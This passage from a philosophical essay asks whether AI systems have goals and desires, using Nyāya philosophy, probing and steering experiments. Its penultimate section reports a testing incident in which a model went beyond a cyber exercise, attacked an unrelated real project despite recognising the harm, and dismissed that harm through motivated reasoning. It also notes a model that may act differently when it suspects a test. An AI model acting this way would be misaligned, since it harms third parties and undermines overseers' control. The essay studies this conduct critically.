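Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. If two goals recommend the same choice in every situation we observe, they fit the behaviour equally well. In the grid experiment, for example, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for pursuing the true reward dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming. But when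 they let a neural network search for a goal that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed above 30. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as though it wanted only those, although the others would have done just as well.

For any two goals, an experimenter can often find a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour, for example by blocking the nearest squares, or by letting the mouse eat its fill of one cheese and then offering it another. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a subtler difference. A rat may sometimes want a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the big yellow cheese and a small pink one. Combining what it does in these two situations can give a different result from working out the best way to reach all three cheeses as a single goal. So even the structure of a goal can affect behaviour. But there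 are always more goals than experiments, so some pairs will remain untested. This limit comes from relying on behaviour, and it applies to people and rats as much as to AI systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate a third problem with two mice competing for the same cheese. If one heads away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse may be taking that into account. As the number of possible decisions grows, the calculations quickly become too long to carry out. This is a serious practical obstacle to scoring AI agents that interact with people and with each other. It doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals, just as the difficulty of predicting the weather doesn't show that there is no definite temperature tomorrow.

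They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations. The first conclusion is true, but "in the eye of the beholder" overstates it. Once observers have fixed the options, the utility function and the situations, their opinions don't affect whether the mouse scores 0.37. However, the formula doesn't provide a reason to choose one utility function over another that fits equally well. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, writes that Dennett's own test makes agency seem to depend on the beholder, and that many people will find this too interpretivist. He proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. This would be a stricter test for the filing, since magnetism explains its movement better than a goal does, but it would not help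 us choose between two goals that explain a mouse's behaviour equally well.

Despite the criticism, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the maximum-entropy measure among formal ways to quantify how consistently a system pursues an objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in a grid with the best possible ones, also examines its inner states, and concludes that researchers need both kinds of evidence.

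### Graded scales

Other tests divide goal-directedness into several abilities and grade each one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect many of them in a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents. The most relevant is the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five scales:

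- purpose, or whether it keeps to a stable goal;
- foresight, or whether it predicts the results of its actions and uses the predictions;
- volition, or whether it starts anything on its own initiative;
- temporal commitment, or whether it keeps a goal over time;
- coherence, or whether its reasoning is consistent.

On the purpose scale, a system at level 1 can restate its goal but is easily diverted, one at level 3 keeps its goal despite distractions, and one at level 4 carries it into new contexts. Separate grades describe a system better than an average would. For example, an assistant that never acts without a prompt but carries out long tasks reliably would get a low grade for volition and high grades for purpose and commitment.

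The survey also includes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity, which runs from pursuing one goal fairly directly, through breaking a goal into parts and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. Another measure, multi-step task resilience, is the percentage of longer tasks in which a system recovers from its own early mistakes. This measure is the closest to James's test, because the system has to change its means while keeping the same end.

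The grades are based on behaviour, but some of the descriptions make claims about what is inside the system. Level 0 on the purpose scale means "no goal representation", yet a system might represent a goal that it never manages to pursue. The scales also give higher grades for persistence regardless of its cause, although an overtrained rat will also keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. As Lassiter and Bent describe the five scales, none involves lowering the value of a result to see whether the system stops. Adding such a test would help to distinguish a system that pursues a result from one that has merely learned a routine.

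*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) comes closer to the problem of the axe. It rates six AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including goal formation, and scores idle and active behaviour separately. The task agents, including Claude Code and Manus, scored 2.3 to 2.4 when active but 0.6 to 1.9 when idle, and users had scheduled everything they did while idle. Presgraves also asks whether a system's idle behaviour would continue without whatever triggers it. Only Airi, a companion system he observed over a longer period, passed this test.

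An axe fails this test because it stops cutting when the woodcutter puts it down. A sleeper's breathing and heartbeat pass because they continue without anyone prompting them. Passing shows that the behaviour has a cause within the system. To find out whether that cause directs the behaviour towards a goal, we still have to put an obstacle in its way.

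## Inner states and ownership of goals in AI systems

The traveller at the misleading signpost may want water or want to avoid it, and his walk doesn't show which. With a trained AI system, researchers can examine more than behaviour. They can record its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a text, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them where the system represents the well as being. They can also change the activations and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

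### Maps and plans inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this method to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model receives a whole grid as text, including walls, its own position and a goal square, and moves one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across, with layouts ranging from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a rule such as "go right and down".

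The researchers then trained a probe on activations from just before the model began to reason about its move. The probe correctly identified what was in a square about 70% of the time. Its maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two steps off. When the researchers checked the model's moves against these maps instead of the real grids, 58% of the apparent mistakes were correct. A Nyāya author would compare these moves to walking towards a mirage.

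Part of that figure could be chance, because some wrong moves would be correct even on an unrelated map. In a maze without loops, only one move is best, so a wrong move would be correct on an unrelated map roughly a quarter of the time, compared with 37% on the probe's maps. On a nearly open grid, two directions usually lead towards the goal, so the chance rate is about half, compared with 88% on the probe's maps. The evidence that the model acts on an inner map is therefore good for open grids and weak for mazes.

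A second probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It rarely predicted a long sequence correctly, but it got the first five moves all correct 7% of the time, which is far better than chance.

None of this is desire, because a map with the well marked on it is a cognition and a plan to turn left is closer to effort. To isolate a desire, researchers would have to keep the map the same, change the model's goal, for instance by telling it to avoid the goal square, and then look for what had changed inside the model.

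It is also unclear whether the map the probe reads affects the model's moves. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activations that the probes had read, one layer at a time, had no effect. What the probe reads could be a reliable sign of whatever produces the moves without helping to produce them, like Medhātithi's smoke, which is a sign of fire but does none of the cooking.

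Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result casts doubt on inferring an unfamiliar network's goal from its weights, since different weights can perform the same task. It casts less doubt on comparing one network's activations in different situations.

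Their other, better objection is that a probe could miss part of a goal. A mouse may be searching for something yellow without any idea that it is cheese, so a probe that found "yellow" would not show that the goal is cheese. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells seem to track progress through a task rather than the specific goal. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes something similar in language models, a pattern of activations that reflects whether the model is on the right track. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changes the model's stated confidence and how often it goes back to try something else. A state like this could help keep a system working towards a goal without representing what the goal is.

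### A state that controls choice

The strongest evidence of a state that functions like desire comes from choices between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose which task to do from each of a series of pairs. They scored each task based on these choices and trained a probe to predict the scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Adding "you adore cheese" to a model's prompt raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese and made the model more likely to choose them.

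The researchers also used a technique called steering, in which they added the pattern the probe had found to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. At the strongest settings, Gemma chose the task with the added pattern about 99% of the time. A random pattern of the same size had no effect.

This comes close to a thick desire. The state has causes of its own, and changing it changes the choice while the words stay the same. Two copies of Gemma with different steering resemble the two patients who agree about the treatment although only one goes. But we don't know that the copies agree. Steering may change how good a task appears to the model, and Gregory, who thinks desires are beliefs about reasons, could say that a desire is nothing more than that. The same probe also separates true statements from false ones, which is odd if it detects only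 what the model is pursuing. It may detect something more like general approval.

### The argument that language agents have desires

A language agent is a language model inside a program that records observations, goals and plans as readable text and feeds them back to the model. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most theories of belief and desire imply that language agents have both. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every other resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans.

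The party planner was disposed to do what it believed would bring the party about, and on one popular theory that is enough for desire. On Dennett's view the agent also wanted the party, because little besides that goal connects all the conversations it had that day. A stricter theory requires an inner representation that has content, causes behaviour and fits the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent meets this requirement too, since its memory contains sentences about what it wants, and these affect what it does.

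On some theories, however, a desire must include a disposition to feel pleasure, so a system that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could be moved by a desire to do her duty without any pleasure. Ruth in her low spell might be such a person, but without some other sign of desire, she would have one only in the thin sense.

Anscombe's shopper raises a difficulty for the stricter argument. His shopping list has content and affects what he buys, but the man, not the list, wants the butter. The sentence in the agent's memory could likewise be a note that has an effect only because the language model tends to act on such notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the desire belongs to the whole agent and not to the file. This seems right, but then finding the sentence isn't enough to show that the agent has the desire, and we also need to know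 what the rest of the system does with it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model without such a program has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

### Devaluation tests for models

One way to find out is a devaluation test like the ones done on rats. Researchers would change the value of an outcome the model already acts to bring about, without retraining the model or telling it to act differently, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

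Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to find her a dentist because of an X-ray, and it starts contacting surgeries. A message then arrives saying that the X-ray belonged to another patient, but it doesn't mention appointments. If the agent stops, or asks Ruth whether she still wants to go, its behaviour depends on what the appointment is worth to her. If it carries on, it might be following a routine, or it might be acting on her command, like Prabhākara's sacrificer, who sees that he has been told to do something and sets about it. Ruth can distinguish these by withdrawing her request. An agent following her command will stop, while one following a routine may not.

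The grid experiments include a case of roughly this kind, although the researchers didn't design it as a devaluation test. In one version, a locked door stood between the model and the goal, and the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs, with no new training. Removing the door changed the key's usefulness, not how much the goal mattered, so the result bears more on Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion than on their desire criterion.

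However, the key still influenced the model's moves. Three quarters of its mistaken moves in the grid without a door were towards the key. In another grid, where two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it had something like the overtrained rat's habit alongside its ability to adjust.

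Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, changed the value of an option directly. They made a steering pattern by comparing a model's activations on passages about good states, such as relief, with those on passages about bad ones, such as dread. The model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. In the strictest version, it wrote all of this text without steering. The researchers then ran the text through the model again, adding the pattern only during the visits to one zone. Finally, they switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone to continue in.

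The words were identical whichever pattern the researchers had added, and only the stored results of the model's earlier processing differed. Yet the more positive the pattern, the more the model favoured that zone, and a negative pattern steered the model away from it. The effect was robust in five of the seven models.

In one respect this improves on a prompt that says an outcome doesn't matter, because the model can't be following a visible instruction. But the model had no settled practice of going to either zone, so the experiment doesn't show that an existing pursuit ends when its object loses value. It is also doubtful that the pattern creates a desire, because the effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, and the steering also changed the model's predictions about a person who had been to neither zone. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model represents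 the value as a property of the zone, available to anyone who is choosing. In Nyāya terms, this is cognising the zone as a source of pleasure, which should lead to a desire but isn't yet one.

Training seems to supply the connection between this cognition and choice. Berg and Kaiser found almost no effect in a base model, which has learned only to continue texts. The effect appeared mainly at a later stage, when developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) reports a related change in a small model, Qwen3-4B. Removing a similar pattern reduced the effect of good versus bad outcomes on the model's announced moves by only 2% before reinforcement learning on mazes, and by 19% afterwards.

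These results suggest that a network can have the cognition of value without the corresponding motivation, which would be good evidence that the two are different states. But a base model may just be continuing a story about two zones rather than treating the final question as a choice.

### Goals from prompts, roles and training

An agent could pass all these tests and still have no goal of its own. Vātsyāyana would say that such an agent moves because of a quality of its user, as the axe does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need a similar rule, because their argument could otherwise imply that companies and the characters in a carefully planned novel have desires. They compare such things to a marionette. However complicated its behaviour, explaining each movement involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that nothing whose behaviour is explained this way has beliefs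 or desires of its own.

This is better than Vātsyāyana's principle because it doesn't treat everything someone made or set going as an instrument. The woodcutter directs every stroke of his axe, but Ruth doesn't think about which surgery her agent will try third. List sets a similar condition for control over actions, that the system's own beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. But these conditions concern who produces the behaviour, and the agent may choose the third surgery by itself while still serving Ruth's goal.

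A goal's origin also does not settle whose goal it is. The calm captain got his goal of holding the bridge from his superiors, but it is still his. It is more useful to ask what the goal depends on now. If Ruth's agent stops searching for dentists as soon as she loses interest, its goal is borrowed from her. If it keeps searching against her wishes and finds ways around her attempts to stop it, the goal is no longer hers.

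Prompted goals don't always stay as the user set them. *Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift in language-model agents, describes simulations in which agents managed a share portfolio with competing goals, such as high profits and low emissions. When asked afterwards what their goal was, some agents described a mixture of the goal in their instructions and the competing one. This is more likely to be confusion about the task than the beginning of independence.

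When an AI system may be playing a role, it can be hard to tell what its goal is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we can often work out what an animal believes because we know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety. With a language model, we may know neither its beliefs nor its goals. A prompt that describes a situation may change what the model believes, or the model may treat it as a cue to play a role.

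Researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. In another scenario, Gemini played a secret service agent who lies to the President about a security breach. With prompts of this kind, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual account of itself. An actor who plays a murderer wants the scene to go well and doesn't want anybody dead. Gemini's lie to the President could be a similar performance, whereas its claim to be Qwen seems more like a false belief.

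Gilg and colleagues studied how playing a role changes a model internally. Their probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when they gave Gemma an evil character. Steering with the pattern they had found in the ordinary assistant still controlled the choices of the other characters they tested, moving the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average. The characters therefore share some of the mechanisms behind preference but prefer different things. The researchers found no clear sign of a single agent with its own preferences behind all the characters.

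This is awkward for anyone who, like Vātsyāyana, requires the knower, desirer and agent to be one and the same. A Buddhist, who needs only a connected series of states, can say that the evil character's aims belong to one stretch of the series and the assistant's to another.

Goals that come from training depend less on the prompt. *The Value Axis* describes models that learned in training to pick a certain word from a list. The word then scored higher on the value pattern, and the increase carried over to ordinary sentences. Developers wanted that preference, so Vātsyāyana could perhaps assign it to them, as he traces a jar to the potter. He can't do the same with GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to favour useless keys, because nobody wanted the model to have it. That tendency may be only a habit. But if training produced an unwanted tendency that also passed the tests for pursuing an end, the instrument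 argument would give us no reason to say that the end was someone else's.

### A judgement of harm that did not stop the act

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it attacked an unrelated software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

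Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They added more and more evidence to the model's own summary of its work so far that its target was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the target. With more evidence, the model said more often that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked as often as before. Even when they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

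Most of the other models the researchers tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. One newer model didn't attack, but this may be partly because it more often treated the situation as a possible test of its conduct.

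The experiment complicates the claim that sentences in an agent's memory are its beliefs. Beliefs usually affect both what an agent says and what it does, but the added sentences changed what Mythos 5 said about the target while leaving its actions mostly unchanged.

For Viśvanātha, harm is an obstacle only when the agent has it in mind, and this fits the results surprisingly well. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about real harm. In the rest, the obstacle may never have arisen. The answer and the attack also came from separate continuations of the same summary, so the answer could not have influenced the attack.

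In other runs the thought of harm did arise, but the model found reasons to dismiss it. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that its target was simulated. For example, it took signs that a programmer used AI tools as evidence that the programmer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the target was real. They call this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles the case of the believer whose passion hides the thought of hell from him. A state that keeps a task fixed and biases reasoning about harm in the task's favour performs some of the functions of desire.

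The researchers suggest a less dramatic explanation, which is that training a model to avoid harm may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. Smith and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its behaviour. The incident is still evidence that some aims persist when the apparent beliefs around them change. The Institute had set the task, so the original end was not the model's own. But nobody at the Institute wanted the attack, so the model wasn't carrying out someone else's intention in the way an axe carries out a woodcutter's.

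### Desire without pleasure

Although Nyāya philosophers regard cognition, desire and effort as qualities of a conscious self, much of their account of action could apply to a system that feels nothing. A cognition contributes to action by affecting which acts the agent takes to be possible, useful or harmful, and a map that guides a model's moves can do this without anyone being aware of it. Effort explains why an agent with a plan starts to carry it out. The requirement that the same subject know, want and act can also be understood as a requirement about how these states are connected.

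Nyāya philosophers can cite our awareness of our own desires as evidence, but nothing a model says about itself is equally good evidence. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) notes that it is contested whether models are inclined to report their inner states accurately, since training for helpfulness may lead them to say what users seem to want. But awareness is only how we find out about a desire, and doesn't make a state a desire. Nyāya already accepts that a sleeper makes efforts she can never perceive. Steering offers another way to find such a state, with the advantage that a researcher can change the state and observe the effects.

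Viśvanātha's claim that all wanting ultimately aims at happiness or freedom from unhappiness does require feeling. On this view, a system that can't have either would have means that led to nothing it wanted for its own sake.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss theories on which an experience is pleasant because the person having it desires it. If one of these theories is right, a system with desires might have pleasures too. But this doesn't help Viśvanātha, who explains desire by pleasure and so can't also explain pleasure by desire.

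Aversion may seem more promising. When Berg and Kaiser gave one model a tool for controlling its own steering, it regularly removed a negative pattern, more often when the pattern was stronger. It didn't tend to give itself a positive one. We would expect something in pain to behave this way, but Berg and Kaiser leave open whether the model experiences anything.

Nyāya philosophers make one exception, for God, who wants to make a world although he needs neither happiness nor relief. But God is still conscious, so this exception would not persuade them that an unconscious machine has desires. With any lesser agent, Viśvanātha would ask what it ultimately wants its results for. An AI system's prompt and training explain how it came to aim at a result, but they leave his question unanswered. A follower of Prabhākara wouldn't need an answer, because on Prabhākara's view an agent can act simply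 on seeing that something is to be done.
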